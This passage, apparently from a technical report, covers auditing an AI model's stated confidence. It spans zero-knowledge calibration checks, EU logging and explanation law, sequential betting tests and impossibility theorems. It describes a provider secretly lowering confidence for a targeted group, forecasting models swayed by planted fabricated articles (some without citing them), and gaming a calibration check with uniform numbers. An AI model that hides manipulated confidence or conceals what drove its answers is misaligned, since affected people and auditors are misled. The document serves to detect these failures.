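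The Confidential Guardian defence checks whether a model's answers are right much more often than its confidence suggests. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers. The provider uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the confidence its committed model gives in each case, then groups the cases by confidence. It must prove that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every group. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

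Rabanser and colleagues tested the attack and the defence on one synthetic data set and four real ones:

| Task | Targeted group (share of cases) | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan (2.16%) | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Predicting high income | Married people in professional jobs (8.39%) | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
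| Estimating age from photos | White men (22.92%) | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Classifying photos of objects | Willow trees (1.00%) | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every test. The gap in the targeted bin reveals the attack more clearly than the overall ECE does. An ECE of 0.029 for the loan model would look quite good to someone who didn't know the earlier figure.

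Some of the increases in ECE are also suspiciously large. Willows are 1% of the photos, and changing the model's confidence on 1% of cases can change the ECE by at most 0.02. The ECE rose by 0.116, so the retraining probably changed the model's confidence on other photos too. If a provider changed only the confidence on willows, the overall ECE would rise less, and the auditor would depend even more on the separate bins.

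The defence works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people from the reference cases, detection became less reliable on every data set. The provider could supply the cases more cheaply, but the auditor would then have to trust it not to choose easy ones. A provider can also make the attack harder to detect by choosing a larger ε, though this weakens the attack because it lowers confidence less. Poor calibration can also happen by accident, so failing the check doesn't prove malice.

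The tests cover only lowered confidence. In the supplier case, a provider that profits from signed orders would want to raise the AI's stated confidence. The check should catch this too, because it measures gaps in both directions.

The time and data the proof requires are the biggest obstacle to using it on language models. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model. For the age model, it took an estimated 333 seconds per case and required exchanging 1.27 gigabytes of data each time. At that speed, 1,000 photos would take almost four days, and the age model is tiny compared with a large language model. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only classifiers, which don't write their confidence as text.

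### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or checking people's credit, to be able to log events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these include events that help identify risks or monitor how the system operates. Article 12 doesn't mention confidence values. It specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but they don't have to record how strong the match was.

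The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Organizations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, but a dispute over a decision could easily start later than that.

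Technical standards could supply the details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The logging standard is still a draft. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists the draft's main topics, which don't include confidence values, although the detailed requirements still could.

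The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. That data could include confidence values, but an order can't recover values that were never saved.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organization must explain "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

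Under Article 86, a stated confidence could count as a main element of a decision if it determined the result, for example if an employer rejected every applicant whose confidence value was below 0.75. But the article doesn't mention confidence values or require anyone to store them. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. That would be difficult without the confidence value and the threshold.

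The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the personal data. An explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

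If the automated result is a probability, such as the chance that a customer will pay, the ruling's reasoning covers how the customer's data produced that probability. But the ruling doesn't require a company to save a model's stated confidence or show that the evidence supported it.

None of these rules would help the buyer in the supplier case. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing suppliers, and the GDPR covers only data about people. A buyer who wants an auditable record should require one in the contract with the model's provider.

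## Testing the number against outcomes

Suppose the buyer's contract did require a record, so the auditor has the file, the stated 0.80 and the delivery date. The auditor can compare the 0.80 with what happened, but will learn very little about a single order this way. Comparing many orders is much more informative, though mostly about the model's general tendencies.

### What one late order shows

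If the right probability of on-time delivery was two in three (the 0.67 that the file supported), a late order had a probability of 1/3. If 0.80 was right, it had a probability of 1/5. The late order's likelihood ratio in favour of 0.67 is therefore

(1/3) ÷ (1/5) = 5/3, or about 1.7

That is weaker evidence than one of the reference letters. Suppose the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the right number was 0.67 and a 90% chance that it was 0.80, or odds of 1 to 9. The late order changes the odds to 5 to 27, so the probability that 0.67 was right rises from 10% to about 16%. An on-time delivery would have lowered it to about 8%.

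A more extreme alternative doesn't help much. The late order counts most heavily against 0.80 if the alternative is that the order was certain to be late. Even then the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5, which raises a 10% suspicion to 36%. No alternative can achieve a ratio above one divided by the probability that the stated number gave to the outcome. A single event can therefore come close to refuting a number only if the number was near 0 or 1:

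| Stated probability of on-time delivery | Likelihood ratio for 0.67 after a late order | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 33 | 79% |
| 0.999 | 333 | 97% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 100% |

(At 0.999, the auditor should check the delivery date before blaming the model. A clerical error might easily be more probable than one in a thousand.)

The Brier score doesn't get around this, because a single score mixes luck with judgement. If the right probability is q and the model states p, then

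expected Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

With q = 2/3 and p = 0.80, this is 0.222 + 0.018 = 0.240. A perfect forecaster would expect to score 0.222, and the model's error adds only 0.018. But the actual score is either 0.64 or 0.04, depending on the delivery, and that difference of 0.60 is so large that a single score can't reveal the 0.018. If the model had stated 0.67, it would have scored 0.44 for a late order and 0.11 for an on-time one. So the mistaken 0.80 gets the better score whenever the order arrives on time, which happens two times in three.

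Averaging over many forecasts removes most of the luck, but an average score is still hard to interpret on its own. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities could be the best possible for a hard task or poor for an easy one.

### How many orders it takes

The auditor can collect other orders for which the model stated 0.80 and multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose the auditor wants a combined ratio of 20 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so

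orders needed ≈ ln 20 ÷ average ln(likelihood ratio) per order

If two in three is right, an on-time order has a ratio of (2/3) ÷ 0.80 = 0.833 in favour of 0.67 and a late order has a ratio of 1.667. Two thirds of the orders arrive on time, which gives

average = (2/3) × ln 0.833 + (1/3) × ln 1.667 = 0.0487

orders needed ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0487, or about 61

Telling 0.75 from 0.80 is much harder. If 0.75 is right, the ratios are 0.9375 for an on-time order and 1.25 for a late one:

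average = 0.75 × ln 0.9375 + 0.25 × ln 1.25 = 0.00738

orders needed ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.00738, or about 406

A buyer who placed one such order a week would wait almost eight years. Both figures are averages, and slightly too low, because the last order usually pushes the ratio past 20. At a ratio of 20 to 1, an auditor who started with a 10% suspicion would be 69% sure, not 95%. Getting to 95% would take a ratio of 171 to 1 and about 106 orders.

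Large errors take far fewer forecasts to detect. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% probability, but only 15% of them came true. By the same formula, about six independent forecasts would expose an error of that size.

The other orders must also be like this one. If only some of the files for which the model stated 0.80 contain redundant letters, the overall rate of on-time delivery will lie between 0.67 and the rate for the files without them, and the auditor will need more orders to notice a problem.

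### Checking as the orders arrive

An auditor would rather not wait for a fixed number of orders before checking the results. But repeated checks are risky with an ordinary significance test, because each run has, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who keeps applying such a test to an endless stream of cases will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model is fine.

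Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), which applies them to weather forecasts, explains the evidence as the capital of someone who bets against the forecaster and reinvests the winnings. Suppose the auditor starts with 1 euro and bets against 0.80, using 0.67 as the alternative. Each late order multiplies the capital by 5/3, and each on-time order multiplies it by 5/6. If 0.80 is right, the average multiplier is

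0.20 × 5/3 + 0.80 × 5/6 = 1

The test for secretly substituted models in the section on keeping records relied on the same property, with a limit of 10. Here, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 euros to 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the inequality in the same way. Six late orders in a row would take the capital past 20 euros, as would 21 late orders out of 63.

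The auditor has to choose the alternative in advance, and with a bad choice can miss an error in the stated number. If the right number is 0.75, a bet on 0.67 slowly loses money, even though 0.80 is wrong. One remedy is to split the starting euro among several alternatives and add up the results. With ten alternatives, the bet on 0.67 starts with 10 cents and must grow 200-fold to reach 20 euros if the other nine end up worthless. That takes about 109 orders on average instead of 61.

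Orders pending at the same time cause another problem. A port strike could delay thirty of them, and multiplying by 5/3 thirty times would count one strike as thirty independent pieces of evidence, much as the model counted one inspection as two. The paper on inflation forecasts shows that the simple product loses its guarantee in a related case, when forecasts are made several periods ahead. A corrected version is valid but much less likely to detect a real error.

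Lenders, like the buyer, have to check their forecasts against outcomes that arrive one at a time. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) develops a sequential monitor for loan-risk models. The monitor tests the calibration slope, which measures whether the real odds rise as steeply as the model predicts.

### Suppliers the buyer refused

These tests all use only observed outcomes. The buyer signs only when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.75, so nobody learns how the refused suppliers would have performed. If the stated confidence is 0.60 for suppliers who would deliver on time 90% of the time, the buyer rejects good suppliers, and the records never show the mistake.

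Refusals can also distort the results above the threshold. Suppose the model states 0.80 for 90 suppliers, of whom only 60 would deliver on time. The buyer phones their referees, gets a bad feeling about 20 suppliers and refuses them. Of those 20, 16 would have been late. Of the 70 orders that remain, 56 arrive on time, which is 80%. The model was overconfident, but it looks perfectly calibrated because the buyer refused many of the suppliers who would have been late.

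Without assumptions about the 20 missing outcomes, the auditor can say only that the on-time rate for all 90 suppliers lies between 56/90 and 76/90, or 0.62 and 0.84. That range includes both 0.67 and 0.80. The buyer could narrow it by placing small trial orders with a random sample of refused suppliers. If the buyer tries one in ten, each trial represents ten refused suppliers. The trials cost money and lead to some late deliveries, so a buyer might reasonably prefer to leave the question open.

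Some outcomes are missing for more ordinary reasons. Zhao, Kim and colleagues note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) that people often learn outcomes late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up on all its patients. Patients who stop coming may differ from those who return, so an auditor shouldn't assume the observed cases represent the rest.

### How a good average hides bad numbers

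Pooling files can hide errors even when every outcome is on record, as it did with the 60 files in the section on choosing a standard. Suppose the model states 0.80 confidence that the order will arrive on time in each of 200 files. In half of the files, the evidence supports 0.95, and 95 of those orders arrive on time. In the other half, it supports 0.65, and 65 arrive on time. The overall on-time rate is 80%, which matches the stated confidence, but all 200 numbers are off by 0.15.

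The Brier score includes this loss but doesn't show its cause. Stating 0.80 every time gives an average score of 0.160, while stating 0.95 and 0.65 where they belong would give 0.1375. The difference is 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. *Beyond calibration* calls this the grouping loss, because it comes from grouping cases that deserve different numbers. The auditor can't calculate it from the stated numbers and outcomes alone, because they don't show which files belong to which half.

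*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a language model could be overconfident about citations to academic papers and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated over both together. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the error hidden by this kind of averaging and found it was substantial, both in groups the researchers had chosen and in groups a decision tree found by searching for the largest discrepancies. The models in that study, such as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, are old and small, so its figures may not carry over to current models. But opposite errors can cancel out in any model's average.

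A good average also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. Suppose suppliers learn that the model counts letters without checking where they come from, and more of them start sending two letters from one inspection. If these weaker files grow from half of the total to 80%, the on-time rate falls to 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.71. The model's 0.80 is then no longer calibrated, even though the model hasn't changed.

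Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, describe a bank with this problem. If its credit forecasts are calibrated on average and its applicants are a random draw from the usual population, at most 25% of the customers it approves will be unqualified. But if only people the bank overrates apply, it loses money on every one.

### Calibration within groups

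An auditor can catch this error by checking groups separately. Sorting the 200 files by whether the letters share a source gives on-time rates of 65% and 95%. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this check to many groups that may overlap, such as new suppliers, casting makers and files with two letters. It requires the stated numbers to match the observed frequencies within every group.

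Developers can also use the list to improve a model. They find a group where the average stated number is wrong, shift the numbers in that group by the size of the gap, and repeat. Roth and colleagues give the exact gain from each shift:

fall in Brier score = group's share of all cases × gap²

Lowering the stated confidence for the shared-source half of the files from 0.80 to 0.65 reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Raising it for the other half to 0.95 reduces the score by the same amount, for the full reduction of 0.0225.

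Checking groups separately is only a partial repair because each group needs enough orders of its own. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the supplier is new and whether the letters share a source, divide the files into 1,024 combinations. Telling 0.67 from 0.80 takes an average of about 61 orders per combination, or about 62,000 in all. An auditor who checks many groups will also get false alarms by chance. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 100 groups, the auditor can require a ratio of 2,000 to 1 in each group instead of 20 to 1, which raises the average number of orders needed per group from 61 to about 156.

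*Bet on Features* (2026) combines group checks with the betting approach, but for forecasts of quantities. It ranks calibration on average as the weakest requirement and calibration with respect to every listed feature as the strongest. A model can meet even the strongest requirement and still be wrong about files that differ in a way nobody listed. In the supplier case, someone must first think to ask whether two letters rest on the same inspection. Farran's monitor has a related weakness. In tests on simulated data, it took much longer to detect a change that was confined to part of the data.

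### What no finite record can certify

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor can't use outcomes to certify a forecaster once the groups are so small that each holds a single file.

The theorem is about forecasts of quantities, such as the number of days until delivery. The forecaster states a probability distribution for each file. To check it, an auditor finds where the actual outcome falls in that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the order took 34 days and the forecast gave a 90% chance of 34 days or fewer, the position is 0.9. A forecaster is individually calibrated if, for every file, the position would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The error for a file measures how far the positions depart from this, from 0 for a correct forecast to 1/2 at worst.

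The forecaster in the theorem is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same forecast for the same file. A verifier is any procedure that takes the forecaster and a finite set of files, each with its one outcome, and returns "yes" or "no". No exact file ever appears twice. Proposition 1 then states:

*If a verifier returns "yes" with some probability κ above zero, there is another possible world in which the forecaster's error is at least 1/4 for every file, and in which the verifier still returns "yes" with probability κ or more.*

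The proof constructs that other world. Start with a world where delivery times are partly a matter of chance. For every possible file, draw one delivery time from that file's true distribution and fix it forever. In the new world, the file completely determines the delivery time. A forecast that spreads its probability over many days is then wrong for every file, because the position is always the same number u instead of varying from 0 to 1. The error works out as

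u² ÷ 2 + (1 − u)² ÷ 2

which is smallest at u = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

The verifier can't detect the change, because it reads each file once, with one delivery time drawn from the original distribution, just as in the original world. For a randomly chosen fixed world, the verifier's overall chance of returning "yes" is therefore still κ. That chance is an average over all the fixed worlds, so at least one of them must give a "yes" with probability κ or more.

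So if a verifier approves a perfect forecaster 95% of the time, then in some other world it will at least as often approve a forecaster that is wrong about everyone. More data doesn't help if the files never repeat. The argument turns the example of God choosing the rainy days in advance into a theorem. Zhao and colleagues extend it to groups, showing that no verifier can certify that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated in every large group that someone might pick out afterwards. In the fixed world, for example, someone could split the files by whether the outcome fell in the upper or lower half of its forecast. Both groups would be badly calibrated, and at least one would contain half or more of the files.

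This theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no events like the one in the supplier forecast, but Barber (2020) provides a counterpart that does, in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* She considers any method that uses past cases to give an interval for the probability in a new case. Whatever the world is like, the interval must contain the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time.

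Barber proves that such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, coded 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The reason is again that the true probabilities might all be 0 or 1, and the past cases can't rule this out. The intervals therefore have to be wide. If every case really has a probability p of at least 0.5, and the permitted error rate α is smaller than 1 − p, then

average length of the interval ≥ 1 − α ÷ (2 × (1 − p))

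For p = 0.80 and α = 0.10, the average length is at least 0.75. An interval that long, such as 0.25 to 1.00, is useless to a buyer whose threshold is 0.75. The number of past cases doesn't appear in the formula, so a million deliveries would not lower this minimum. For probabilities close to 0 or 1, a different formula gives a much lower minimum, such as 0.05 for p = 0.99.

An auditor who assumes that similar files have similar probabilities can learn about one file from others like it. But Zhao and colleagues warn that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of features grows, since few files are then similar in every respect.

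These theorems limit what outcomes can establish, but they don't rule out every judgement about a single number. Even if the late delivery had been determined in advance, nothing in the buyer's file revealed it, so the file would still have supported 0.67. (The section on choosing a standard covers whether a single delivery has a true probability at all.) An auditor can reach 0.67 by reading the letters, but can't confirm it for this one file by counting deliveries.

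### Randomizing the forecast

Zhao and colleagues also found that a forecaster can get around their theorem by randomizing. Before it answers, the model draws a random number r between 0 and 1. It then tries to state a distribution in which the outcome will fall at quantile r.

Suppose the model expects delivery after 30 days. If it draws 0.9, it states a distribution centred on, say, 24 days, which puts 30 days near the top. If it draws 0.1, it centres the distribution on 36 days. Any one forecast is deliberately off, but the direction of the error is random, so no group of suppliers gets forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

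An auditor can check this with one outcome per file by comparing the outcome's position with the recorded r. Suppose the two differ by more than a set tolerance in at most a share δ of all cases. Then, with 95% confidence, the share of such misses in a sample of 1,000 cases will be at most δ + 0.04. If nearly all positions are close to r, the forecaster is close to individually calibrated.

This method sacrifices precision. Suppose the model draws 0.5 and states a bell curve centred on 30 days with a standard deviation of 4.7 days. If the order takes 34 days, the outcome's position on the curve is 0.80, far from 0.5. To keep the position below 0.55, the model would need a standard deviation of about 32 days, which would make the forecast almost useless to the buyer. The method therefore works best when the file nearly determines the outcome and the uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance.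 A useless forecaster can also pass by stating distributions so wide that the actual outcome hardly changes the position, so developers must reward precise forecasts separately.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on data about crime rates in US communities. Training for individual calibration reduced the error in the worst-served 20% of test cases but made the forecasts less precise. Ordinary recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's numbers, reduced the average error but did little for the worst groups. In a simulated bank, the randomized forecasts did worse than ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but much better when customers exploited the bank's mistakes.

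The method wouldn't help the buyer much. It doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, and averaging several random forecasts for one file removes the guarantee. Someone deciding about one order could also reasonably object to a forecast that depended on a random draw.

### Passing a test without knowledge

A good calibration record doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about what it is forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can achieve calibration on any sequence of outcomes without such knowledge.

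The forecaster has to randomize. Otherwise, as *U-Calibration* (2023) explains, an opponent who knows its method can make every forecast wrong by at least 0.5. The opponent prevents the event whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher and causes it whenever the forecast is lower.

Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey proves a slightly weaker version of the result by treating forecasting as a game. Nature, an imaginary opponent, chooses the outcomes, possibly at random, and tries to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. If the forecaster knew Nature's random strategy, it could calculate the probability of rain each day and state it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, which would keep its expected calibration error below a small limit. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without knowing Nature's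 strategy, by choosing a suitable random strategy of its own.

A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) proves that if a test compares forecasts with outcomes, gives its verdict after a finite number of cases, and seldom fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass it just as reliably on every sequence of outcomes.

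The reason is again the minimax theorem, which applies because any random strategy Nature might use is itself a set of true probabilities, and a forecaster who knew them would pass by stating them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows the possible tests, because a random choice among good tests is also a good test. Shmaya later removed the requirement that the test reach a verdict in finite time and extended the result to essentially every test that can be defined mathematically.

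How much should this worry an auditor? The ignorant forecaster in these proofs knows the test and adapts to past outcomes, while a model that reads one supplier's file usually sees neither. The strategy may also be impossibly hard to compute. The 2011 survey describes a fast test by Fortnow and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could efficiently find the factors of large numbers, which nobody is known to be able to do. A far simpler trick is more likely in practice. A provider could state 0.50 for every new supplier, because half of them deliver on time, and pass a calibration check without reading any files. (The section on rewarding honest numbers returns to gaming.)

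Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. The score is the sum of a calibration part, which anyone can make small, and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecaster sorts cases with different outcomes into different bins. In an example from their paper *Calibeating* (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, always correctly, and another states 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

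A Brier score alone still can't show whether a forecaster is good, because 0.25 is also the best possible score if every day really has a 50% chance of rain. It becomes informative when compared with another forecaster's score.

Other tests avoid Sandroni's result by using more than the actual outcomes. Dekel and Feinberg, for example, proposed a test that takes the whole forecasting method as its input, including what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. According to the 2011 survey, tests of this general kind can detect ignorant forecasters, but some might take an extremely long time.

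### Testing two forecasters against each other

Comparing forecasters is more practical. As the section on choosing a standard explained, two models that often disagree can't both match the outcomes in the cases where they differ. Roth and colleagues also calculate how much a correction gains. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. Split those cases by which model gave the higher number. The larger group makes up at least α/2 of all cases, and at least one model misses the actual rate there by at least ε/2. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least

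(α ÷ 2) × (ε ÷ 2)² = α × ε² ÷ 8

Because a Brier score can't fall below zero, this can happen only a limited number of times before the models nearly agree.

This helps with the hidden errors in the 200 files. Suppose a rival model checks where letters come from and states 0.65 or 0.95, while the original model states 0.80 for everything. The auditor can bet against the original using the rival's numbers. After each order, the capital changes by

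factor = rival's probability for the outcome ÷ original's probability for the outcome

A late order that the rival rated at 0.65 multiplies the capital by 0.35 ÷ 0.20 = 1.75. If the rival's probabilities are correct, the capital reaches 20 to 1 after about 39 orders on average. The original model is perfectly calibrated over the same orders, so an ordinary calibration check would not have found the error. The auditor also didn't need to think of shared inspections, because the rival's probabilities already separated the files.

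The economists Feinberg and Stewart designed a related test that compares two forecasters. It takes only the cases where one forecaster said, for example, 0.80 and the other said 0.65, and checks whether each is still calibrated on those cases. An ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this test against someone who knows the true probabilities, because it doesn't know in advance which cases its rival's forecasts will select.

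The choice of score can affect which forecaster comes out ahead. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecasting method calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule. The same isn't true of refinement. The paper constructs two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but not on another proper score. An auditor should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, preferably one that reflects what errors cost the buyer.

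The comparison also needs many fresh cases that neither model saw in training. The number needed grows roughly as 1 ÷ (α³ × ε²), so halving α, the share of cases on which the models may still disagree, takes about eight times as much data. A provider could reuse the cases, though. Roth and colleagues show that one moderately sized set, kept for this purpose, can be used to test a model against a very large number of challengers.

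The models can agree and both be wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when no forecaster knows the truth, all of them can pass a comparative test with false forecasts, without coordinating. AI models can also share an error they learned from similar training data. If the original model and its rival both count the shared inspection twice, both will output 0.80 for the buyer's file, and the auditor will have no disagreement to test.

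## Re-running the decision with the evidence changed

An auditor can check whether a model counted the shared inspection twice by removing one of the two letters from the file and running the original model again. This works even if every available model makes the same error. If the model treats the letters as independent, its stated confidence will fall. It should stay the same, because the remaining letter still contains everything the inspection found.

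Checking outcomes can fail to reveal this kind of dependence, even in large samples. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave three current models, including GPT-5.6, an invented news article before asking them to forecast stock movements. The models got the direction right 52% of the time with the article and 48% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the article pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. Most forecasts had come to follow the article, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

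### Replaying the supplier file

The auditor first replays the recorded file unchanged to see how much the stated number varies by chance. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecasting system twice on the same 500 questions. Although each forecast was the median of five samples, the two runs differed by 0.06 on average. That system used a small model, but when Zhang and Stadie re-ran current models with no article added, about 17% of the stock forecasts changed direction.

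The auditor then makes one change at a time:

- remove a document
- add a misleading one, such as a complaint about another company with a similar name
- group the same documents differently, for instance by putting both letters under one heading
- edit a single fact

After each change, the auditor compares the average stated number and the written reasoning with those from the unchanged replays.

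For the supplier, the most useful edit is to the inspection date in the second letter, so that the letters seem to rest on two separate inspections. These are the numbers to expect from a model that counts the shared inspection once and from one that counts it twice:

| Version of the file | Counts it once | Counts it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One letter removed | 0.67 | 0.67 |
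| Both letters removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second letter given a different inspection date | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The new date changes the first model's stated confidence but the loss of a letter does not, while the reverse is true of the second model. With a standard deviation of 0.08, about 20 runs of each version would measure a difference to within 0.05, enough to tell 0.13 from zero.

Changes in probability are easier to compare as odds. Removing one letter from the second model's evidence lowers its probability by 13 percentage points, and then removing the other lowers it by another 17. Each removal halves the odds, so the model gives the two letters equal weight.

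### Removing news articles one at a time

Sarfati and colleagues published a large-scale test of this kind in July 2026. They work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which builds forecasting models. Most of the study concerns Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the company's small model built on the open model Qwen3-8B. Silico, Goodfire's AI research system, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results.

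The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a hearing, and most came with about five news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer was right. For 354 questions, the researchers deleted one article at a time, renumbered the rest and ran the model three times. They compared the average stated probability with the average from three runs on the original prompt.

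They also measured whether the reasoning changed. Two runs on the same prompt never produce quite the same text, so they first measured how similar the original runs were to each other. They then subtracted the similarity between the original runs and the runs with an article missing. A result above zero means removing the article changed the text more than chance usually does.

Of 1,303 article removals, 460 moved the average probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone who read only the reasoning would often miss which articles had influenced the forecast.

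The result would be worrying if the 460 shifts were real, but three runs per version are too few to be sure. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, then

standard error of the difference = s × √(2 ÷ 3)

With s = 0.08, the standard error is 0.065, which is larger than the 0.05 threshold. Suppose that removing an article never had any effect. If the stated numbers follow a bell curve, chance alone would still push many cases over the threshold:

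| Standard deviation of single runs | Standard error of the difference | Cases above 0.05 by chance | Expected number out of 1,303 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.024 | 4% | 54 |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 22% | 288 |
| 0.066 | 0.054 | 35% | 461 |
| 0.08 | 0.065 | 44% | 579 |

If the standard deviation between runs were 0.08, chance would produce more large shifts than the researchers saw, so the true figure was probably smaller. But a standard deviation of 0.066 would be enough to account for all 460 large shifts. Sarfati and colleagues wrote that they expected the shifts to exceed ordinary variation between runs. They report that comparison for the reasoning text but not for the probabilities, so the paper doesn't show how many of the 460 shifts are more than ordinary variation.

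The 23% has the same problem. When a removal has no effect, the text score should be at or below zero about half the time. If 214 of the 460 cases were pure noise, they would produce about 107 cases of unchanged reasoning, which is the number the researchers found.

Open-ended questions add a complication, because each stated probability refers to the answer the model gave in that run. At the temperature used in these tests, the model often gave different answers to the same prompt, so an average of three probabilities may mix confidence in one court with confidence in another. The supplier question avoids this problem because it has only two possible answers, and the auditor can always ask for the probability of "on time".

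Assuming a standard deviation of 0.08, twenty runs per version would have reduced the margin of error to 0.05. That would have taken about 33,000 runs in total, which was probably feasible, since the team ran 29,600 just to study the effect of temperature.

### Adding a misleading article

Sarfati and colleagues also added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. In 81.2% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly. In another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. It adopted the false evidence without mentioning the article in only 12 questions, or 2.5%.

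This rate suggests much more honesty than the 23% from the removals, but the two aren't comparable. The planted-article test counted a question as open if even one of the three runs mentioned the article. A misleading article written for the question is also easy to notice, whereas a removed article may have been one of several that supported the same answer.

Adding any document can change the AI's stated confidence, so this test needs a control. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on the topic, average forecasts rose by 0.03 to 0.07. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*NAACL*, 2026) found that contradictory or irrelevant documents tend to inflate a model's certainty. An auditor who adds a misleading letter to the supplier file should also run a version with a neutral letter of similar length.

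As a control, Zhang and Stadie used a genuine article from the same period. The genuine article changed 22% of the decisions on stocks, while the invented article changed 64%. For yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and similar sources, the figures were 17% and 52%. Most of the effect therefore came from the invented claim rather than the extra text.

A model that follows a plausible article it can't check may not be making a mistake. The same researchers showed four models single passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't verify recent events. Some movement toward such an article is reasonable, and an auditor would need to know how much.

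Changing the source of a document is a cleaner test, because the auditor usually knows which way the stated confidence should move. Lu and Zhang attributed the same five invented articles to major news agencies, to obscure websites and to the outlets most common in their collection. The articles raised the forecasts by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, so the source made almost no difference to the models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the supplier file, the auditor could replace a well-known customer's letterhead with that of the supplier's sister company. If the AI's stated confidence stayed at 0.80 after that change, it would be hard to defend.

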